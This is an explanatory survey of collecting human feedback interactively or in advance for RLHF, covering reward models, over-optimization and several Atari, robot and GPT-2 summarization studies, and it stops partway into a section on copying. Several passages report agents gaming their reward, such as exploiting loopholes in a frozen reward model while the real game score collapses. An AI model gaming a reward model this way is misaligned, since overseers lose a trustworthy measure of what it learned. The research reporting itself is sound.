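# Interactive and fixed-dataset human feedback in training and evaluating AI systems

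## What it means to collect human feedback during training or in advance

Human feedback consists of people's judgments of an AI system's outputs, which developers use to train and test systems. The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. People can make all their comparisons before the reinforcement learning begins, which is fixed-dataset feedback, or keep comparing the model's latest outputs as it changes, which is interactive feedback. Many papers use the terms "offline" and "online" instead, but they use them loosely, and some work called "online" involves no new human judgments.

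### From comparisons to a trained policy

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the training procedure into three steps. Developers first get a language model that can follow instructions, usually by training one on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model produce outputs, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

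The preferences are mostly comparisons. A labeler, someone who judges outputs for pay or as part of a study, sees two outputs for the same input and marks the better one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert says the method works partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The mark is only relative, so when both answers are wrong, the labeler still picks the less bad one.

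To get from comparisons to scores, developers assume a model of choice that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. Each output has a hidden quality r, and the chance that a labeler prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference in quality:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)] / s))

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes a noise scale, s, that sets how erratic the labelers are. When s = 1, labelers choose each of two equally good outputs half the time. They choose the better output 73% of the time when the quality gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. A larger s moves both percentages closer to 50%.

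The reward model is a neural network that estimates r. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built theirs from a language model already fine-tuned to write summaries, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training lowers the average of −log P(the labeler's choice wins) over all the comparisons. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the network gives the labeler's choice a 73% chance of winning, and 1.31 if it gives it a 27% chance. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

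In the last step the policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. The quantity it maximizes, for input x and output y, is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An output that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has drifted. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it stops them from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in its own training.

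The second purpose arises because the reward model is only reliable near its data. When training continues past that range, the reward model's score rises but people's real approval does not, which is called over-optimization. To measure this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with a little optimization but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

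Measuring this with people at many points is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulated labeler. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, had it label pairs of outputs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As policies drifted from the starting model, the true score first rose and then fell. Training the smaller reward models on more comparisons made the fall smaller, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they barely beat chance. The true score at any given drift was the same with or without the penalty on drift, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings.

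### Three schedules

When feedback is collected in advance, labelers finish before the policy's training starts, and nobody judges anything afterward. Developers do this mainly because of cost. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) describes the ideal as a person responding to every output the model produces, but notes that this is usually infeasible. Developers therefore train on a stored dataset of inputs, outputs and preferences.

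On a batched schedule, developers collect comparisons, train, and then collect again, including outputs from the new policy. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way, partly to control label quality more closely, and retrained each time on everything collected so far. They called it the "offline setting", although their labelers saw summaries from the current policy. In commercial work, a contract sets the schedule for the batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as running six weeks with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 batches. Because the vendor plans its workforce weeks ahead, a team whose model is not ready may have to keep buying comparisons of outputs it has little confidence in.

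With the continuous schedule, labelers submit judgments while the policy is updating, and the reward model keeps training on them. Labelers have to be available for as long as the training lasts. The three schedules differ only by degree, because a single batch is a fixed dataset and ever smaller batches approach continuous collection.

### New outputs and new judgments

The usual terms don't match these schedules. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two distinctions that other authors often merge. "On-policy" and "off-policy" describe whether the current model or some other source produced the outputs. In reinforcement learning, "online" and "offline" describe whether interaction continues or the data stay fixed. Neither pair specifies whether a person has looked at the new outputs, because the feedback on them can also come from a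 reward model or an automatic test. The outputs and the human judgments therefore need to be described separately.

| | Human judgments old (gathered before training) | Human judgments new (gathered during training) |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs old** (from people, other models or an earlier policy) | Training directly on a stored set of examples or comparisons | Asking labelers for more judgments of stored outputs, or an expert for more demonstrations |
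| **Outputs fresh** (from the current policy) | Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model | Batched and continuous collection |

Ordinary RLHF with a fixed dataset belongs in the lower left. Suppose labelers compare 10,000 pairs in January, and in March the policy produces a million outputs during training. The reward model scores all million by extrapolating from January's judgments, and no person has read any of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the reward model's job as sparing developers from asking people about every output. But the new outputs add no information about what people want.

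Sun argues that this procedure largely avoids the problems of learning from stored data, because a language model can generate its own continuations and so train on the situations it will encounter. This is true of the policy but not of the reward model, whose training data stay fixed while the policy changes.

The boundaries of the lower-right category are also imprecise. Lambert points out that calling preference data "on-policy" often means only that the outputs came from the current family of models, perhaps from an earlier checkpoint. When feedback is collected in batches, each round starts with newly generated outputs, which become less representative of the model as it trains further.

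### A behavior too rare to label

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. In RLHF, the training itself causes this shift, and some arithmetic shows how large it can be.

A fixed set of 10,000 pairs contains 20,000 outputs. If the starting model shows some behavior, such as inventing a source, once in 100,000 outputs, the set will contain 0.2 instances on average, with an 82% chance of containing none. The labelers have therefore probably expressed no view on the behavior, and the reward model will score it by its resemblance to other things. If that score is high, training will make the behavior more common. If the rate rises to 1 in 100, a new set of 10,000 pairs from the changed policy would contain about 200 instances, nearly all paired with an output that lacks the behavior. A reward model can learn from these comparisons.

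The drift penalty does little to prevent this. Raising one behavior from 1 in 100,000 outputs to 1 in 100, with all other outputs kept in the same proportions, adds only about 0.06 to the KL divergence, because the divergence is an average over all outputs and only about one in a hundred is affected. For comparison, picking the best of 1,000 outputs, a common way to optimize against a reward model, gives a divergence of about 6 by the formula that Gao and colleagues use.

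A reward model can still be accurate where it lacks examples. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. The larger version agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). But a fixed dataset cannot correct a wrong extrapolation once the policy has begun to exploit it. Theorists discuss this as a problem of coverage and have a formal measure for it.

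Aouad and colleagues study how much drift a given number of comparisons can support. They find that the real gain over the starting model grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K reaches log M, more drift adds no real gain and risks over-optimization. Because of the logarithm, extra data of the same kind help slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the maximum gain by about 12%. The formula fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, all from a simulated labeler. The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about which outputs are good, as with a fixed dataset. It doesn't cover pairs drawn from a policy that earlier judgments have already improved, so the theorem sets no such limit on interactive collection.

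### The classical result on imitation

The best-known mathematical argument for interactive feedback concerns demonstrations, where an expert shows what to do at each step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes a learner that copies an expert through a task of T steps, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step. If the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert meets, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. On some tasks, this excess does grow with the square of T.

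The bound on expected errors, T²ε, grows with the square of the number of steps, T, because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first error and more steps that the error can affect. Once the learner has left the expert's path, it faces situations that no demonstration covered. With T = 100 and a chance of a first error at each step of ε = 0.001, a learner that never recovers has a 9.5% chance of making at least one error and makes 4.9 errors on average, while the bound is 10. If errors did not lead to further errors, the average would be 0.1. At 200 steps, the bound rises to 40.

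If the expert instead labels the situations that the learner gets into, and ε is measured there, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterward. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each of the T replacements adds at most u, and only when the two disagree. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T, but if a single mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

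DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is an algorithm for reaching a small error on the situations the learner itself encounters. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. Then, in each round, the learner acts, the expert marks what it should have done in each situation that came up, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. The guarantee holds for one of the policies in the series, and it requires a strongly convex training loss and a class of policies that includes one that does well on all the collected situations. With only a few runs per round, it also assumes on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 250,000 in the example, ignoring constant factors.

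The experiments needed far fewer. In one, a person supplied the steering for a racing game whose track floats in space, with one lap of about 1,000 data points per round. A learner that saw only the expert's own laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. This learner belongs in the upper right of the table, with new human input on old situations, and the new input helped very little. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert, the learner trained on expert play kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

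*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) narrows the claim by showing that the quadratic growth comes from a particular way of training and analyzing the learner. Fixed demonstrations also give linear growth if the learner trains to give the expert's actions high probability (the logarithmic loss, standard for language models), its class of policies includes the expert's, the expert acts deterministically, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on fixed demonstrations without further assumptions.

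Recent work examines when interaction helps in cases these conditions don't cover. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, trained language models on arithmetic puzzles and school mathematics. When the expert was a further-trained version of the student's own base model, the student could match it from stored examples alone, and feedback on the student's own answers added nothing. When the examples came from a source the student could not represent, the student fell well short. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a similar result for simulated walking bodies, where error grew with task length more because of such a mismatch than because of too few samples. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, emphasize noise instead. If an expert errs at random in 5% of steps, only 0.6% of 100-step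 demonstrations are free of error, and they prove that the number of stored demonstrations a learner needs can grow exponentially with length. If the learner can query the same noisy expert on its own situations, it needs only polynomially many. Sriraman and colleagues also take it as known that interaction helps even when teacher and student share an architecture, but Zhang and colleagues did not find this in their tests.

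Both 2026 papers use models, not people, as the language-model experts. Human labelers are noisy, and no policy reproduces a person exactly, so both exceptions probably apply to them. But a comparison of two finished answers gives much less information than a correction at every step, and none of these bounds applies to RLHF as it stands.

### Three kinds of test data

Developers' choice of test data affects how well they can tell whether interactive collection has helped. The easiest choice is a held-out split, a part of the collected data that they keep out of training. Gao and colleagues held out 10,000 of their 100,000 simulated comparisons. Developers can use such a split to check whether the reward model has learned the labelers' choices or only memorized the training pairs. But the split has the same kinds of outputs as the training set, judged under the same instructions, so it can't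 be used to measure how the reward model does on outputs the policy has yet to produce. It also reflects any habits of the labelers. Accuracy on a fixed preference dataset is still the common measure of reward models, though *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) treats as an open question whether this accuracy predicts how well the trained policy will do. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that two reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimization.

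A test split can also mislead when someone compares interactive collection with a fixed dataset, because each model has an advantage on the split taken from the same dataset as its training data.

An independent test set comes from different people or a different procedure than the training data. Besides testing on news articles, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred the edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, which showed a bias toward longer summaries. A test like this finds the faults its makers thought to look for, and because the test set is also fixed, a policy can change in ways it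 doesn't cover.

Over-optimization in the strict sense shows up only in new human judgments of new outputs, as when Stiennon and colleagues had labelers judge summaries from increasingly optimized policies. These judgments are the most expensive of the three, and they go out of date as soon as the policy changes again. They also reflect the labelers' biases. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for the length of their models' longer summaries, the labelers' preference for them dropped by about 5 percentage points, although the larger model still won about 65% of the comparisons with human-written summaries. If labelers reward length in both training and testing, extra length counts as quality in the test.

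## Games and simulated worlds: feedback throughout training or only at the start

Video games and simulated robots are convenient for comparing the two ways of gathering feedback because training takes little compute and most tasks come with a score that researchers can hide from the policy and use as a test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared the two in a side experiment. The paper's main work was scaling up learning from human preferences to much harder tasks than earlier work had tried, using eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games.

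### Continuous collection from short clips

The main method runs three processes asynchronously. In the first, the policy, usually called an agent in this setting, acts in the game and trains against the reward model. The second cuts pairs of clips from the agent's play and sends them to a labeler to compare. The third keeps fitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, so the reward changes while the agent is learning to maximize it.

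The labeler compares two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one in which better things happen, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The system discards pairs marked "can't tell". The contractors who did most of the labeling took three to five seconds per pair on average, or between 30 minutes and five hours for a whole run. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 Atari labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

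The reward model assigns a reward to each moment, and the sum over the clip replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula also allows for a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, so the predicted probability that the labeler prefers a given clip never exceeds 95%, however much the clips differ. The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, and the system averages their predictions. To choose which pairs to show the labeler, the system draws ten times as many as it needs and keeps those on which the three networks' predictions differ most.

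The labeling rate falls as training goes on. In Atari, the first 500 comparisons come from an untrained agent's play. After T frames, the rate is roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million), so it halves by 5 million frames and halves again by 15 million. This schedule gives the reward model a reasonable start but keeps some labels for situations that the agent only reaches later. The Atari reward model also trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, so in a run with 5,500 labels, the comparisons of untrained play drop out well before the end.

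In the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. In Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, but in the driving game Enduro it beat an agent trained with the same algorithm on the game's score, because labelers rewarded any progress toward passing a car. Each of these results with human feedback comes from a single run.

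Contractors also struggled to keep to the schedule and labeled at uneven rates. On one robot task, a contractor who departed from the schedule caused irregular progress. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only matched the results from 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that labeling in bursts may be one reason, since it concentrates the labels on a narrow part of the game. A developer who collects all the labels before training doesn't have this problem.

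### Asking every question at the start

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. In the version they call "no online queries", the system gathered all its comparisons at the beginning of training. The agent went on playing and learning, so its behavior was fresh, but the reward model received no judgments of it. They averaged the robot results over 5 runs with 700 comparisons each, and the Atari results over 3 runs with 5,500. (An appendix gives 5,000 for an Atari condition it calls "pretraining", which appears to be this one.)

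"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that agents performed poorly when people gave feedback only at the start of training. It attributes this to distribution shift, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. Maximizing that part can produce bizarre behavior. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

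The early clips probably explain this. An untrained Pong agent often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so comparisons of its play mostly teach the reward model that missing is bad. The reward model can predict nearly all of those comparisons without learning that getting the ball past the opponent is good. Once the agent can return every ball, that is all the reward model has left to learn, but the system is no longer collecting human comparisons.

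In both versions of this comparison, a simulated labeler rather than a person answered every question by choosing the clip with the higher true reward, so the labels were immediate and consistent. This isolates the effect of timing but does not show how people's mistakes, fatigue or changes of mind would affect either schedule. Because a simulated labeler never revises its standards, the only reason a late comparison can be more useful than an early one is that it concerns different behavior.

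Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback in general needs to be intertwined with training. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because its fixed dataset came from the start of training, when the agent had little skill. A fixed set of comparisons that included skilled play might have done better.

### A reward model kept from a successful run

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested something close to a comparison of feedback throughout training with feedback only at the start. Their agents first imitated an expert's recorded play in nine games and then trained against a reward model. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start. Training ran for 500 iterations of 100,000 steps, and the reward model stayed constant within each iteration. The simulated labeler gave feedback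 after every iteration. Human labelers gave it about every six hours, or once every 12 iterations, so their feedback came in roughly 40 small batches.

The researchers took the reward model from the most successful run with simulated labels in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained alongside them, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The frozen model should have made the task easier than a reward model that starts with nothing, because it had already learned from comparisons spread over the first agent's whole training, including its best play.

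| Game | Average score with feedback throughout training | Result with the frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 35,000 | Much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | Much worse |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | Much worse |

The scores in the table come from runs that used the full schedule plus extra comparisons, which the system generated automatically by marking the expert's play as better than the agent's early play. The agents that failed had over-optimized by exploiting loopholes in the frozen reward model, so their predicted reward kept rising while their game score collapsed.

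The first agent could have found loopholes too, but Ibarz and colleagues note that once an exploit becomes common, it appears in the clips and is marked down in the next comparisons. In runs with continuing feedback, they saw the score fall temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. They found lasting exploitation only with frozen feedback. Broad coverage of one agent's history is therefore not enough, because a second agent can play differently and reach behavior that the first never showed.

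The effect depended on the game. The failures were in the three games Ibarz and colleagues had added for being hard to explore, and the researchers don't report a similar collapse in the other six. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye also award points rarely, so many pairs of clips are ties and the reward model has less to learn from. The reward model often gets the timing of a reward only roughly right, and an agent can exploit this in some games.

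### What a hidden game score can measure

Both studies measured success with the game's own score or the robot task's own reward. The researchers hid this information from the agents by blacking out the score on the screen and withholding the signals for a lost life or the end of a game. The score comes from the rules of the game, so an error in the reward model can't raise it. Ibarz and colleagues could therefore see predicted and real performance diverge throughout training without paying people to judge new outputs, which Stiennon and colleagues had to do.

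When the labeler is simulated, however, the game's score also produces the labels, so a test against that score is independent of the reward model's mistakes but not of the feedback. With human labelers, the test is independent of both and can show that the labelers wanted something other than a high score. In Pong and Breakout, labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agents trained on their feedback sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave them an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labelers penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

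Agents trained on human feedback scored clearly lower than those trained on simulated feedback in these three games, and higher only in Beamrider. Labeling errors, which affected 5% to 10% of the comparisons, were part of the reason in Montezuma's Revenge. Labeling continued throughout these runs but did not correct the agents. New judgments can correct a reward model that mispredicts the labelers' preferences, but if the labelers consistently favor something other than the score, more judgments only make the model fit those preferences more accurately.

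Some behaviors have no score. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, and their evidence that it worked was videos. They had given the feedback themselves, so the test was not independent of the trainers.

### Two rounds of tower building

It is hard to write a program that scores how well an agent carries out everyday requests. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of asking someone to put a ball close to a box. Putting the ball inside the box would technically get it closest, but the speaker probably wants it next to the box. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained agents to handle such requests in a simulated playroom, where a person gives instructions or asks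 questions and the agent responds.

Abramson and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate recordings of people playing together. People then gave the agent instructions in five-minute episodes, and labelers watched the recordings and marked the moments when it made progress or went wrong. The labelers made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, some of which showed people doing the tasks instead of the agent. The researchers chose marks over comparisons of whole episodes because two free-form episodes have too little in common to compare.

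The reward model gives a value, U, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. If all the marks between two moments are positive, training pushes U at the later moment above U at the earlier one, using the same logistic formula as for comparisons. If they are all negative, it does the reverse. The agent's reward at each step is the change in U.

The main experiment used a fixed dataset of feedback. The instructions were also recorded earlier. The system replayed a person's side of an episode while the agent acted freely, so the agent couldn't get an answer if it asked what the person meant. Even so, the trained agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions with new people, which was 93% of human players' success rate.

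Abramson and colleagues then collected feedback in rounds on one task, building a tower. They deployed the imitation agent, collected 55,000 episodes, had labelers mark them, trained a reward model, and used it to train a new agent. In the second round they deployed that agent, collected another 66,000 episodes, and retrained on all 121,000. Each round produced a better agent, and the second scored higher than human players. In both rounds they started the reward model and the agent from the imitation agent's parameters, so the second agent's gain did not come from continuing to train the first.

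The second reward model learned from episodes of a more capable agent, but it also had more than twice as much data, so either difference could still explain the gain. Separating them would have required a third agent, trained on 121,000 episodes that all came from the imitation agent. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that repeating the cycle can improve the agent, but not that new behavior is more useful for training than the same amount of old behavior.

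The tower-building test used situations from held-out episodes. The agent took over from a recorded situation, and people marked its attempt as a success or a failure. The situations therefore resembled the training data, but people made new judgments about new behavior. Abramson and colleagues also had six simple tasks, such as placing one object next to another, with programmed checks for success. Agents trained directly on those checks did well on the six tasks but badly with people. The programmed score is independent of the feedback in this case too, but it measures only a small part of what people ask for.

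### Fixed recordings and adaptive questions

In the experiments so far, questions asked later were also about later behavior. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the timing of the questions from the timing of the behavior. It starts with a fixed set of recorded behavior without rewards, and the agent never acts in the environment during training. The method changes which two recordings the labeler compares from one question to the next.

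After each answer, the algorithm retrains several reward models on the comparisons so far. For each reward model it also trains a value function, V, which estimates the total future reward. It then looks for the two recordings, τ₁ and τ₂, and the two value functions, i and j, that make this quantity largest:

|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|

Suppose one value function gives the two recordings 8 and 3, and another gives them 4 and 6. Subtracting the second function's values from the first's gives 4 and −3, so the quantity is |4 − (−3)| = 7. The functions rank the recordings in opposite orders, so a labeler's answer will count against one of them. If the first function instead gives 8 and 7 and the second gives 4 and 3, the quantity is 0. The functions differ by 4 points on each recording but imply the same preference, so a labeler's answer could not be used to distinguish between them.

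Yang and colleagues use values instead of immediate rewards because some uncertainty about rewards doesn't matter. If two actions both lead to a dead end, their rewards may be very uncertain, but a good policy would take neither. A method that selects questions based on disagreement about rewards would still select questions about these actions.

They tested the rule on simulated robot-arm tasks, with a simulated labeler answering only 10 questions per task. On seven tasks, they varied only how the questions were chosen. Random questions gave an average normalized score of 58, questions chosen by disagreement between reward models gave 57, and their rule gave 83. The gain varied widely between tasks. On inserting a peg, the score rose from 14 with random questions to 79 with their rule, but on pressing a button it hardly changed.

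The failure of the disagreement rule agrees with the Atari work. Christiano and colleagues used a rule of this kind and found that it made some tasks worse than random questions did. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it and went back to random pairs. The choice of questions and the source of the behavior are therefore separate decisions, and these studies cover all four combinations:

| | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen in light of earlier answers |
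|---|---|---|
| **Behavior from the current agent** | Ibarz and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
| **Recorded behavior** | The random-question version of OPRIDE | OPRIDE |

In the lower left, no question depends on an earlier answer, so labelers could finish all the work in advance. In the lower right, labelers must answer each question before the algorithm can pick the next, even though they never see the new policy act.

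Yang and colleagues also tested OPRIDE with people. Fifteen evaluators with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game for five Atari games, and the game's score again measured the result. OPRIDE outscored the four competing methods in all five. It scored 257 in Breakout, against 154 for the next best, and 17.8 in Pong, against 15.3. This shows that the method can work with real labelers. But the size of its lead does not measure how much adaptive questions add, because the competitors differ from OPRIDE in more than their questions, and the closest one also chose its questions adaptively.

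Better questions can't make up for behavior that the recordings lack. When all the questions concern recorded behavior, the error bound that Yang and colleagues give includes a term proportional to

√(C log(N|ΔR|) / (N(1 − γ)))

where N is the size of the recorded dataset, |ΔR| is the number of candidate reward functions (counted by the differences they assign between recordings), and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. C measures coverage. For each situation, divide how often the best policy would visit it by how often it occurs in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the recordings, C is at least 100, and the term is at least ten times as large as with C = 1. The number of questions does not appear in it, so asking more of them leaves this part of the error where it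 was. If the recordings omit a situation that the best policy needs, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

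## Summarizing text with GPT-2: continuous collection against one advance batch

In the 2017 comparison on robot tasks and Atari games, a program answered every question. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison with paid labelers and text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time.

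The policy had four tasks. In the two style tasks, it continued a book excerpt by about a sentence, and labelers picked the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. The main summarization policies were trained only on labelers' choices, not on the human-written summaries in these datasets.

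Labelers worked through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. For each question they saw four outputs for the same input and picked the best, because reading a long post costs the same however many summaries follow it. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to four options. If the outputs have scores r₁ to r₄, the chance that the labeler picks the first is

exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

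When one output scores 1 and the others score 0, the labeler picks it about 48% of the time, compared with 25% when all four score the same. Most questions had four outputs from the same policy, which were often similar, so choosing the best was hard. Even two of the researchers agreed on the best output only about 60% of the time.

### How the labels arrived

A training run had 2 million episodes, in each of which the policy wrote one output and received one reward. Before episode n could start, the number of labels had to reach

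l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²]

where N is the total for the run and N₀ is the number collected before training, all on outputs from the original model. Halfway through training, the part in square brackets is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so three quarters of the labels not collected at the start are in. A run with 10,000 of its 60,000 labels at the start, for example, would need 47,500 by then. The last tenth of training brings in only 1% of the later labels. The Atari schedule also put most of its labels early.

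Training paused if the labels fell behind schedule. To make this less likely, the system always kept at least 1,000 questions waiting with labelers. An answer typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the outputs, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). For 5% of the questions, five different labelers each gave an answer so the researchers could measure agreement. The totals count every answer, so 60,000 labels correspond to about 50,000 different questions.

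After its first training, the reward model is scheduled for 19 retrainings at evenly spaced label counts. Each one starts again from GPT-2 and goes once through all the labels collected so far. Labels come in faster early on, so about three quarters of the retrainings fall in the first half of the run. By the same calculation, the last retraining that can affect the policy comes with more than a fifth of the run left. The policy then trains for about 450,000 episodes against a fixed reward model, although the schedule counts as continuous.

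In the advance-batch version, N₀ equals N, so labelers judged only the original model's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues had expected continuous collection to be crucial, so they gathered even these labels through the same fast system. Both versions therefore had the same quality checks, which makes the comparison fairer. But an advance batch doesn't need answers within half an hour, and slower, more careful checking might have improved its results.

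### A tie on style and a gap on summaries

The researchers compared the two versions on 1,024 test inputs for each task. Three labelers judged the outputs for each input, and the majority decided the winner.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Continuous collection preferred | Advance batch preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
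| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Sampling 1,024 inputs gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so both style results are consistent with a tie. The style policies had drifted far from the original model. During training, the researchers adjusted the drift penalty to hold the KL divergence near 10 for positive continuations and near 6 for descriptive ones. Picking the best of 1,000 outputs gives a KL divergence of about 6. Even so, a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs remained good enough. The amount of drift therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a developer needs new judgments.

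On the style tasks, the policies probably had little left to learn from later labels. Policies trained on 20,000 advance labels did only slightly better than those trained on 5,000, winning 52% and 53% of the comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models learned to classify sentiment from very few examples because they had already learned most of what they needed from ordinary text.

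Ziegler and colleagues report two figures for the preference for continuous collection on Reddit summaries, 71% in the paper's introduction and 64% in its table of results. The revised version of January 2020 still contains both without an explanation. Chance in the choice of posts is an unlikely cause, since it would rarely move the result by more than 3 points in either direction. The 71% may be left over from an earlier evaluation, or it may have been confused with a figure later in the paper, the 71% of sentences that the trained policy copied from the Reddit posts. OpenAI's announcement gives no percentage, only a statement that the advance batch performed poorly on summaries. The 64% is the safer figure because the table gives the number of posts and labelers behind it.

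Variation between training runs is a larger source of doubt. Two policies trained the same way can turn out differently, and Ziegler and colleagues had no estimate of how much, because repeating runs with human labelers is expensive. Their other results suggest the variation is considerable. On Reddit posts, the policy with 60,000 continuously collected labels won only 40% of its comparisons against one with 30,000. On news articles, the corresponding policy won 47% against one with 15,000. If a policy can lose to one with half as many labels, some of the advantage of continuous collection could also be luck. The main reason to think the advantage is real is that it was nearly the same on two datasets.

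The researchers also used ROUGE, an automatic score that measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. On news articles, the average of three ROUGE scores was 28.7 with continuous collection and 25.6 with the advance batch. The researchers warn in a footnote that this gap may be largely noise. Among the other continuous runs, the policy with 15,000 labels scored higher (29.6) than the one with 30,000 (27.0), which supports the warning. On Reddit posts, the scores were nearly equal, at 11.2 with continuous collection and 11.1 with the advance batch.

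### Policies that learned to copy

The summarization policies did well with labelers mostly by copying whole sentences from the source. The table below also includes two models that Ziegler and colleagues trained on the datasets' human-written summaries. They then trained one of these on labelers' choices as well. They judged accuracy themselves on 30 sources from each dataset, and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it.

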